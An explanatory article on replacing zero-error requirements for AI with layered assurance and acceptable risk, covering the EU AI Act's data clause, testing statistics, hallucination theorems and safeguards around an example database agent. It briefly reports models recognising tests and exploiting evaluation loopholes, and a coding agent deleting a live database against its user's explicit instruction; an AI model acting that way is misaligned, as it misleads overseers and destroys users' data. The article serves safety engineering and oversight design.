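# Layered assurance and acceptable risk as alternatives to zero-error requirements for AI systems

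## What zero-error requirements, layered assurance and acceptable risk are

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The law closely regulates "high-risk" systems because faults in them can damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 10(3) of the proposal required the data that developers use to build and test these systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The demand for error-free data is an example of a zero-error requirement, a rule or demand that a system make no mistakes, or no mistakes of a given kind, before anyone may use it. Here the rule applied to the data, and other articles covered the behaviour of the finished system.

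The usual alternative to a zero-error requirement combines layered assurance with a judgment about acceptable risk. Layered assurance means putting several different safeguards around a system and providing evidence that together they keep risk within a stated limit. The remaining risk is acceptable if a responsible decision-maker judges, for stated reasons, that it is low enough to go ahead.

### Why the "free of errors" clause changed

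The adopted law has a softer Article 10(3). It requires data sets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", and adds "in view of the intended purpose". Davenport (2025) quotes this wording in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a talk for the European committee that writes technical standards for AI.

The change began in the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate. In autumn 2021 seventeen governments sent written comments, which the Council released in a table, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), after removing some entries. Nine objected to the wording of Article 10(3) or asked to soften it. Slovakia called the requirements unrealistic. The Czech government wrote that "perfect data which are complete and free of errors do not exist" and, like Belgium, proposed the word "reliable" instead.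 Spain suggested "fairly free of errors and fairly complete". Denmark wanted a level of accuracy suited to the system's purpose.

Most of these governments thought the standard impossible to meet. Portugal and Sweden added that meeting it would not always be good. Portugal noted that old data that fail the quality criteria can still have value, and Sweden that developers sometimes need inaccurate or "dirty" data, for instance to build a system that detects hate speech online. Only Austria proposed keeping "free of errors" and adding requirements that data be up to date, diverse and inclusive.

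The Commission seems never to have meant the words literally. According to the Czech comments, its officials had explained at workshops that developers did not have to reach 100%, and that the clause had to be read together with the system's purpose and its risk management. Denmark reported much the same. So the complaint was partly about legal clarity, because a company reading "free of errors" had no way to know that it meant "free of relevant errors".

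France took over the chair of the Council's meetings in January 2022 and added "to the best extent possible" to the requirement for error-free data. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains that training, validation and testing data "can never be completely free of errors". The old wording also fit poorly with the rest of the draft chapter, which required developers to test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" and bring the remaining risk to a level "judged acceptable". Neither duty makes much sense for a system that is supposed to be perfect.

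The European Parliament preferred a different wording. *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, quotes it as requiring that data be "appropriately vetted for errors". A developer can fully meet this duty to check the data even if some errors go undetected. The final text kept the Council's wording, which still sets a standard for the data itself but no longer requires it to be perfect.

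Article 10(3) also sets no numerical limit on errors. A developer who knows that 2% of the labels in a data set are wrong cannot tell from the article alone whether that is good enough. The answer depends on what those errors do once the system is in use.

### Error, hazard, harm and risk

Suppose a company lets an AI agent change its databases. An agent is a program that can carry out actions as well as answer questions, and this one is built on a language model. Employees describe what they want in plain words, and the agent writes and runs the commands.

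An error is a result that departs from what the task called for. For example, an AI agent is asked to delete the accounts of customers who left in 2019, but deletes the accounts of customers who joined that year. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is the agent's ability to delete records, which exists even when the agent makes no errors. Harm is the actual damage, such as customers losing access to their accounts or the company being unable to send invoices.

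An agent that never made a mistake could still be dangerous, because errors and harm occur separately more often than one might expect. If the agent misspells an internal label, that is an error, but probably no one suffers. If a dishonest employee told the agent to wipe the payment records and it did, it would cause a great deal of harm while following the instruction without error.

Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The AI Act defines it this way in Article 3(2), which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the consolidated text of July 2026. The Parliament's negotiating text, available on Digital Policy Alert, separately defined "significant risk" to also take account of how long the effects last and whether they fall on one person, on many, or on a particular group.

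An error rate is not enough to judge risk because it doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Suppose the agent runs 200,000 commands a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong, which makes 20 errors. If all 20 are misspelt labels, someone spends an afternoon fixing them. With the same error rate, the company may not survive if one of the 20 deletes the only copy of the payment records.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards have been applied. Whether it is acceptable is a judgement, and some regulators distinguish acceptable risks from tolerable ones. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a risk as "tolerable" when people are willing to live with it for some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control and continues to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. A "broadly acceptable" risk is small enough that people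 generally regard it as trivial, and those in charge mainly have to keep it that way. The AI Act uses only "acceptable". In discussions of AI, that word usually covers both tolerable and broadly acceptable risks.

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for accepting a residual risk: the risk must be limited, it must be justified, and its assessment must stay open to change. The paper is about robots that keep learning after their designers have finished with them. It gives four reasons why designers will never fully align such robots with human values. It is unclear who may choose the values, and which values they should choose. Values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to build them into a machine with all their exceptions.

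These are good reasons to expect failures, but they do not prove the paper's claim that full alignment is "theoretically and practically impossible". The case for the three conditions does not depend on that proof. Even a very closely aligned robot might learn some behaviour that people find unacceptable, so a high degree of alignment does not by itself show that the remaining risk is acceptable to society.

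The paper compares this to a playground. The builder cannot stop children from falling, but can keep the climbing frames low, make the ground soft and put up warnings for parents, so that accidents are rare and do minimal harm. The comparison is helpful for a household robot that puts the dishes in the wrong cupboard. It is much weaker where the worst outcome is permanent or kills many people, because nothing can soften that harm and the builder can only try to make the accident rare.

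### No errors, no harm of one kind, and a ban

When people say that an AI system "must never fail", they can have quite different demands in mind.

They may want no errors at all. For the database agent, every command would have to be correct, and a single misspelt label would break the rule.

They may instead want to rule out one specific harm, such as the company permanently losing its payment records. The company could meet this demand even if the agent made mistakes every day. It could also protect the records in ways that don't depend on the agent being right, such as denying the agent access to them or keeping a copy the agent cannot reach. A strict rule about one harm is therefore often far more realistic than a rule about all errors, although a copy can fail too, so the company still cannot have an absolute guarantee.

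Or they may want to ban a use. The company could decide that no AI agent will handle dismissals, and its managers would comply by not using one for that. Article 5 of the AI Act contains such bans. A Council of the EU note on the talks (2026) records that negotiators had agreed by April 2026 to add systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

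Lawmakers can, without contradiction, ban some activities outright and decide how safe the permitted ones have to be, as they do in the AI Act. A company can do the same by keeping AI out of dismissals while accepting a small risk of error in the address book. Thinking about acceptable risk may even lead to a ban, because nobody should run a system if no available set of safeguards brings its risk below the limit.

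A person can obey a ban on a use by refraining from it, but the maker of a general system will find it harder to obey a ban on an output the system can produce. If the law banned every image generator that could ever produce a sexual deepfake, whatever trick a user tried, it would amount to a zero-error requirement for image generators. The scope of a ban therefore matters a lot. In the 2026 talks, both sides wanted the new prohibitions "framed narrowly" so that they would not catch systems that are not harmful.

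### The safeguards around the database agent

The company in the example does not ban its agent and does not expect it to be perfect. It puts five layers around it, a layer being one safeguard that can stop an error from becoming harm:

- A rule filter blocks commands that match a written list of forbidden patterns, such as the deletion of a whole table.
- An AI judge, which is a second model, reads each proposed command and flags those that look dangerous.
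- A human reviewer approves or refuses the flagged commands before they run.
- Limited permissions keep the agent's account away from data that its task does not involve.
- Backups let the company restore its data after a damaging command has run.

The list deliberately combines safeguards that act before a command runs with one that only helps afterwards, because a company that relies entirely on catching bad commands has no safeguard left once it misses one. The Council of the EU's 2022 text of the AI Act gives human oversight a similar role. It requires the people overseeing a system to prevent or minimise risks, in particular those that remain after developers have met the other requirements.

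Whether the layers reduce risk as much as the company claims depends on their joint miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that every layer fails to stop. If the agent writes 20 dangerous commands a year, a joint miss rate of 5% means lasting damage about once a year, and a rate of 1% means about once every five years. The company cannot find this rate by looking at each layer separately, because a single cause may make several of them fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a deletion that looks like routine maintenance could get past the filter, the judge and the reviewer.

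Tests before release may also make the agent look safer than it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The agent might then write more than 20 dangerous commands a year in real use, and the company's estimate would be wrong even if it had measured its layers correctly.

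The other question is who may decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company gets the benefit of a fast and cheap agent, while the customers whose records disappear would bear much of the loss. The 2022 draft of the AI Act required that residual risk be "judged acceptable", but did not specify in that sentence who should judge it. It also required that "the user" be told about the risk, but in the draft this meant the organisation that runs the system, which here is the company, not its customers. Even a correct estimate of one serious loss every five years would not settle whether the company may accept that loss on the customers' behalf.

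## What mathematics and statistics say about error-free AI

The claim that no AI system can be free of errors has much weaker support than the claim that nobody can show that an AI system is free of errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample to the first claim. It describes a program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program isn't much use, but it never makes a false statement if the list is right and the calculator works.

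Larger programs could also be perfect in principle. Software doesn't wear out as a brake pad does, so a program that meets its specification today will still meet it next year. But it is hard to find out whether a large program meets its specification.

### The rule of three

Suppose the company's database agent has a probability p of failing on each command, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it gets through n commands without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

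(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which states that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty tests of this length would finish without a failure. The 95% is not the probability that the agent is safe, which would also depend on what the company knew about the agent before the test.

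To show that the agent fails at most once per million commands, the company needs about three million trials without a failure. The agent runs 200,000 commands a year, so collecting that many trials in ordinary use would take 15 years. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million. No clean record can show that a zero-error requirement has been met, because the upper bound on the failure rate, 3/n after n clean trials, never reaches zero.

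In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

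That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were about as deadly as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under four million miles without a reported injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could learn from test drives before release, whereas crash rates measured on public roads come from cars already carrying people.

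### What happens when the model or its work changes

Three million trials without a failure are sound evidence only about the version of the agent and the mix of work that were tested. Suppose the company opens a new office, and 1% of the agent's commands now involve a kind of record that was not in the test. If the agent fails on one in 1,000 of those commands, its overall failure rate could be about 11 per million, eleven times the limit the company thought it had established.

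Updates cause a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an attempt to repair a program can introduce a new fault, possibly one far worse than the original. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. On a strict reading, every update resets the count to zero. If the company replaces its model every six months, each version runs only about 100,000 commands, which can support a limit of 30 failures per million at best.

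A small update may well leave most of the old evidence intact, but to rely on that evidence, the company would need a way to tell how similar the two versions are. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software.

The company could save time by testing the agent on a copy of its database. At one second per command, three million commands take about five weeks on one machine. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the results is correct. A language model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test, as Bengio and colleagues describe.

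### Why testing runs out for the most critical software

Engineers met these limits long before language models. Regulators expect catastrophic failures in passenger aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, calculates how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

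Butler and Finelli then considered two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, watch the failure rate fall and extrapolate. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once the 23rd bug was removed. But that bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

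The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, it could be as high as one in 100. Testing can't show which estimate is closer, because joint failures common enough to invalidate the independence estimate may still be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli give an example in which a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failures, even though they were 1,000 times more frequent than independence would imply.

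They do allow an exception for systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that readers kept crediting them with a fixed numerical limit, which they had never set because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

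### What prior evidence can add

Passenger aircraft fly with software that nobody has tested for a million years, and their safety record is very good. Their makers rely on tests, but also examine how the system works and how they built it.

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how much depends on evidence other than testing. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a given time without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will fail within the same length of time again. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. Someone who will test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million without failure must already believe, before the test starts, that the program will run for roughly a million hours without failing.

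*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers can justify such a belief. If studying the design makes them 95% confident that it contains no faults, then n hours of testing without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. They also don't need to justify the system's whole working life at the start. If the first year involves 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing may be enough, and a first year without failure then helps to justify the second. Critics object that early users bear more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but consider it ethical as long as the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage.

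The method works only if the 95% is justified. A development process's past success isn't enough to justify it, because by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next project falls short. Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, and that this is currently infeasible for AI because a model learns its behaviour from examples and its inner workings are opaque. If they are right, the developer of an AI agent cannot claim the tenfold bonus and must rely on counting trials without failures.

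In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini list three honest options for when the evidence cannot show that a system meets its requirement: use the system with limited confidence, don't use it, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They say the third is a decision about acceptable risk, which people should make openly as a social and political matter instead of stretching the technical evidence.

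### What the hallucination theorems prove

The argument so far has been about what anyone can demonstrate, but there are also theorems about errors that some language models must make. These theorems concern hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, in base models. A base model has learned the patterns of a huge body of text, in a stage called pretraining, but developers have not yet trained it further to be helpful and accurate.

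Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets a minimum hallucination rate for base models that holds even if every statement in the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". It starts from an easier task: given a statement, decide whether it is valid or an error. A language model can do this by counting a statement as valid if it assigns it a high enough probability. A model that is bad at telling the two apart must also be bad at producing only valid statements, and the authors prove that

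error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Calibration here means that the model gives its high-probability statements, taken together, the same total probability as they have in the training text.

Some facts have no pattern to learn. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from the birthdays of other people. For facts like these, the minimum error rate depends on the share of training examples that give a fact appearing only once in the whole text. If many people's birthdays appear only once, there are probably many other people whose birthdays don't appear at all, and for them the model can only guess. With s for the share of such one-off facts and N for the number of training examples, the theorem states that, with at least 99% probability,

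error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, it must get at least about 18% of the questions wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9 and the minimum falls below zero, so the theorem rules nothing out.

The proof assumes that the facts are random, that each can be written in only one way, that the training text has no errors and that the questions resemble those in training. Several of these assumptions favour the model. Errors in the training text, for example, would tend to make it hallucinate more. The proof also assumes calibration, which is the assumption that developers can choose not to meet. Pretraining pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, because a model with a larger δ could improve its training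 score by simply rescaling its probabilities. Later training may have other goals, and GPT-4 was well calibrated before that training but less so afterwards.

This is why a model that may decline to answer can avoid the minimum error rate. The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, but a base model gives it about as often as the training text does, whether or not the model has the fact. A model that says "I don't know" exactly when it lacks the fact makes no errors. Because it no longer imitates the text, δ is large and the minimum disappears. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Declining lets a model avoid wrong answers, but it still can't supply a birthday it never learned or solve problems that are too hard for any computer, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.

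### Fewer misses, more refusals and false alarms

Declining to answer prevents some errors but also withholds correct answers. Suppose someone asks a model 1,000 questions. On 700 of them it has a 98% chance of being right, on 200 it has an 80% chance, and on the remaining 100 it has a 30% chance. If it answers everything, it gets about 124 wrong. If it answers only when it is more than 90% confident, it gets about 14 wrong but withholds about 190 correct answers. To eliminate the last 14 errors, it would have to refuse all 1,000 questions, because its confidence is the same for all 700 remaining answers and doesn't show which are wrong.

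Developers have had little reason to build models that say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests for language models and found that nine gave no credit for that answer, so models scored best by guessing. They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a 90% threshold, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. This should discourage bluffing, but it doesn't eliminate errors, since a model that is right 95% of the time should still answer.

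The AI judge that checks the database agent's commands faces the same trade-off. Suppose it gives each command a danger score, and the scores of safe and dangerous commands form two overlapping bell curves whose centres are 3.5 standard deviations apart. The agent writes 200,000 commands a year, 20 of them dangerous. The company can choose how high a score must be before the judge flags a command:

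| Safe commands flagged | False alarms a year | Dangerous commands missed a year | Review time at two minutes per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 3.6 | 33 hours |
| 3% | 6,000 | 1.1 | 200 hours |
| 15% | 30,000 | 0.14 | 1,000 hours |

Going from the first row to the second prevents about 2.5 misses a year and takes 167 hours of work, which may be worthwhile if each miss could destroy customer records. Going from the second to the third prevents about one more miss a year and takes 800 hours. The only setting that guarantees no misses flags every command, which makes the judge useless. A better judge would separate the two curves further and reduce both kinds of mistake, but as long as the curves overlap, the company has to trade one kind against the other.

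### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think it is too early to settle for trials and thresholds. They want to prove that an AI system is safe instead of sampling its behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out the best-known version of this programme. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three parts. A world model describes how the system can affect its surroundings. A safety specification states the property the system must have. A verifier checks that, according to the world model, the system satisfies the specification.

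For the database agent, the world model might describe what each command does to each table. The specification could be that no payment record ever disappears unless a copy exists elsewhere. The verifier would have to prove that a command follows this rule before it runs, and the system would reject any command without a proof. The company wouldn't need three million trials, because the proof covers every case in the world model, including cases that no tester thought of. It also wouldn't have to understand how the language model works internally, since the verifier checks only the model's commands. This is a serious answer to the argument from testing, and it looks promising for a narrow rule like this one.

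The company can still lose payment data even if the proof is correct. Suppose the world model leaves out a setting that makes the database delete a customer's payments whenever someone deletes the customer's account. The verifier approves the deletion of an old account, and the database deletes the payments too. Or suppose the world model is accurate, but the agent changes every amount in the payment table to zero. The specification holds because no record has disappeared, but the company can no longer tell who has paid.

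The chance of a failure is at most the chance of a failure when the world model and the specification are right, plus the chance that one of them is wrong in a way that matters. If the proof limits the first chance to one in a billion but there is a 1% chance of an important mistake in the world model, the company can claim only that the overall chance of failure is at most about 1%. Making the proof stricter would hardly lower that figure, so the company would do better to check the world model against the real database.

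Littlewood and Strigini raised a similar objection to software proofs in 1993. They expected better tools to reduce mistakes in the proofs, but saw the gap between a formal description and the real world as the deeper problem. In 2011 they added that the tools had improved, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without that record, it is hard to say whether 1% is too high or too low.

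Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world, only one with enough detail for the specification. Where possible, the model should err on the side of caution by allowing for more effects than can really happen. Their definition also permits several world models, or a probability distribution over them, so that the guarantee can reflect uncertainty about which one is right. This helps only with uncertainties that the designers have thought of, and not with a database setting that is missing from all of the models.

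By mid-2025 the programme was a recognised line of research but still some way from general use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists work on formally verified code, on world models with formal guarantees and on building large systems from small verified parts, but notes that trustworthy world models "remain challenging to construct". It also suggests that the method may not extend to every task, since a physicist could write down a formula for steering a rocket but not the procedure by which she recognises her own mother. In the June 2025 version of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

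They do see a place for proofs in simpler components that constrain the AI. The database agent's permissions are a good candidate. A short program that denies the agent any access to the payment table is far easier to verify than the agent, and the proof would hold whatever the language model wrote. It would still depend on the real database enforcing those permissions, and it would not cover the tables that the agent has to change to do its job.

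## How the layers are built and what each one does

An employee asks the company's database agent to delete the accounts of customers who left in 2019. There are 1,200 of them. The agent misreads the request and writes a command that would delete the 9,000 accounts of customers who joined that year. The layers around the agent determine whether those customers lose their accounts.

### Training and instructions

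The first chance to prevent the mistake comes before the request, when developers train the model to be careful and the company writes instructions for it, such as "never delete an active account". The model receives these instructions only as text, so nothing forces it to follow them. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The paper's main example is a coding agent that deleted a live database although its user had clearly told it not to change anything. Such failures can happen without an attacker, since even a missing file can set off a series of dangerous actions.

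Better training still helps. If it cuts the agent's dangerous commands from 20 a year to 10, the other layers have half as many to stop. But several adjustments to one model make only one layer, because they all depend on that model's understanding of the request. Suppose the company chooses a model with safety training, trains it further on its own data and tells it to double-check every deletion. If the model has taken "left" to mean "joined", it will check its command against the wrong meaning and find no error. Baracaldo compares a model to a doughnut whose hole developers can shrink but so far cannot close, and advises against using a model to guard itself. Bloomfield and Rushby also find it hard to call safeguards inside a model independent of it.

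They also doubt that training will remove the most serious failures, using an example from the safety researcher Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers have probably seen all its faults and can fix them. The second system's developers have seen only about 1% of its faults, so fixing those would hardly change its failure rate. Nobody has shown which system a language model resembles more, so the doubt is reasonable but unproven.

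### Trusting the model or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to make an AI system safe. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers try to make the AI component good enough to rely on, through training, testing and built-in safeguards. Under the "dependability" perspective, engineers assume that the AI will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler systems that they can understand and check by ordinary methods. Bloomfield and Rushby favour dependability because it can give strong assurance for the whole system while assuming little about the AI.

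A conventional guard works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An AI can fly the drone while a conventional navigation system measures its position and a conventional guidance system turns it back at the edge. Neither system needs information about why the AI chose its route. F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses guards of this kind.

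A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to locate pedestrians, which usually requires AI. That AI may misread the road too, but without it the guard may have to rely on something as crude as a radar and an emergency brake. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the vehicle's task, for example by giving a shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

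Most real systems mix the two perspectives, and Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power as a model. A control system runs the plant. If the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes while keeping the plant running. If the plant crosses the edge, a shutdown system stops it. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system is useful because it reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. The database agent's AI judge could serve a similar purpose. The company can't guarantee that the judge will catch a bad command, but each one it catches saves the staff from restoring data from a backup.

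### Narrow permissions and limits on use

Each time the agent sends a command, the database checks whether the account that sent it has permission to perform that operation on that table. If not, the database refuses the command, however convincing the agent's reasons are. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and running its programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that prevents them from reaching other systems.

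Permissions cannot stop an agent from doing harm with access it needs. This agent must be able to remove accounts, so the database would let it remove the wrong 9,000. The company could narrow the permission further by letting the agent only mark accounts as closed and having a separate program erase them 30 days later. The mistake would then lock out 9,000 customers, but their data would still exist for those 30 days.

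Permissions add almost no delay. Their main drawback is the work of keeping them up to date, because an agent without the access it needs for a legitimate task will fail until someone grants it. An administrator tired of access requests may grant too much.

The company can also limit the agent to the conditions it was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain. For a self-driving car this might be motorways, and for the agent it could be the record types that the company has tested, during hours when a reviewer is on duty. The company then needs a detector for when the agent is outside these conditions, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this detector needs assurance too. It will easily detect records with a new label, but it may miss that a new office uses the familiar "date" field for the day a contract ends.

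### Checks before the command runs

The rule filter intercepts the command on its way to the database. Baracaldo recommends the design that security engineers have long used for access control, in which one component intercepts each action, another decides whether to allow it, and the rules are stored separately. The company can then change a rule without rebuilding the agent. The filter must cover every route to the database, because it can't block commands from a script that connects directly.

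A rule against deleting a whole table won't stop the agent's command, which deletes only some of the accounts. A better rule would first count the affected records and send any deletion of more than 5,000 to a person. That rule catches this mistake, but would have missed it if only 800 customers had joined in 2019. The filter checks only the command, not the employee's request, so it can't detect a mismatch between them. It is fast and uses little compute, but it will also hold up legitimate clean-ups.

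The AI judge receives both the request and the command, so it can detect that one is about leaving and the other about joining. Baracaldo advises enforcing precise rules with ordinary code and using a model only for vague ones, such as "don't delete anything the customer would miss". A model can also turn a written policy into code, which then runs the same way every time. But Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that the code may leave out an exception. Someone therefore still has to check it against the policy.

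The judge is also limited by its input. If the database's two date columns are named "date_1" and "date_2", and the input doesn't explain them, the judge can only guess what they mean. Experiments would have to show whether it tends to miss the same commands as the filter.

If each check takes one second and costs one cent, the judge adds 56 hours of waiting and $2,000 in fees a year for the agent's 200,000 commands. False alarms would probably cost more, because a 3% false-alarm rate leads to 200 hours of review a year.

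### Escalation to a person

A flagged command waits for a human reviewer, whose decision depends heavily on what the screen shows. If it shows only the command, the reviewer has to notice one wrong column name to catch the mistake. If it also shows "9,000 accounts, 7,400 of them active this month", the mistake is hard to miss.

The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. It is safer not to run the command. An approval should cover only the exact command on the screen, so the agent cannot change the command afterwards. Qi and colleagues also list a takeover channel that lets a person take control of the task instead of just approving or refusing a step.

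Reviewers can overlook things too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a tendency either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely. Trials can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. The delay that review adds is easier to predict. A review may take two minutes, but the employee will wait an hour if the reviewer is in a meeting.

### Monitoring during and after use

Suppose the reviewer approves the command and 9,000 accounts disappear. The remaining layers can only limit the damage.

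Logs record the request, the command, the judge's score, the approval and the result. They don't stop anything, but staff need them to find out which accounts are missing and why. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered them. Logs can contain a lot of customers' personal data, and the company may have to remove some of it. Baracaldo suggests standard error codes for agents, like the "404" for a missing web page, so that people can trace a failure through several systems.

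An anomaly alert compares current activity with the usual pattern. If the agent normally deletes 50 accounts a day, deleting 9,000 in a minute will trigger the alert, but wrongly deleting 12 will not. The company may learn about those 12 only when customers complain. Incident reports like these are slow, but they can reveal harms that no one thought to measure.

Drift detection compares activity over longer periods, for example by checking whether this month's commands still resemble those in the tests. It can show that the agent is handling many records from a new office, but not whether it is handling them correctly.

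Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend checking the smaller claims that a safety argument relies on. The maker of a self-driving car might claim that the car stays at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often breaks this rule, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety argument is probably flawed. Measures of how often such claims fail are called safety performance indicators, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for them. The company could similarly count how often its agent tries to delete an active account. A rising number would be a warning even if the other layers had stopped every attempt.

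This monitoring takes storage and staff time. A sensitive alert will also go off during every legitimate clean-up, so people may start to ignore it.

### Fallbacks and recovery

A fallback is a simpler, safer state or procedure that takes over when the main system fails or is unsure. The agent could abstain and ask the employee, "Do you mean customers who left in 2019 or who joined in 2019?" This takes a few seconds, but becomes annoying if every request prompts a question. The company could also hand the job to an ordinary program in which the employee chooses "departure date" and "2019" from a menu. The program can do only a few jobs, but programmers can test each of them. The most drastic fallback is to stop the agent altogether.

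Stopping the agent halfway can itself do damage, for example if it has deleted some customers' accounts but not yet their orders. Databases can prevent this by grouping commands into a transaction, so that either all or none take effect. Until the transaction is final, the company can cancel it, which is called a rollback.

After that, the company needs its backups. Suppose it makes one every night at 2 a.m., and the agent deletes the accounts at 4 p.m. Restoring the backup brings the accounts back but loses 14 hours of everyone else's work. To avoid this, the database can record every change made since the backup and replay those changes up to just before the deletion. The company also has to notice the loss in time. If it keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the mistake after 40, none of them contains the missing accounts.

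The agent's account should not have permission to delete the backups, and a person or a tested program should carry out the recovery. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading AI systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Backups take storage space and rehearsal time, since a company that has never tried to restore one doesn't know whether it works. They also can't undo what has happened outside the database, such as a customer missing a delivery.

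### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple monitor checks that the system stays within safe limits and hands control to a simple backup if necessary. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, which is easier because both are simple, but they don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, which may be a neural network. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, since the complex controller can propose any action but has control only while the safety conditions hold.

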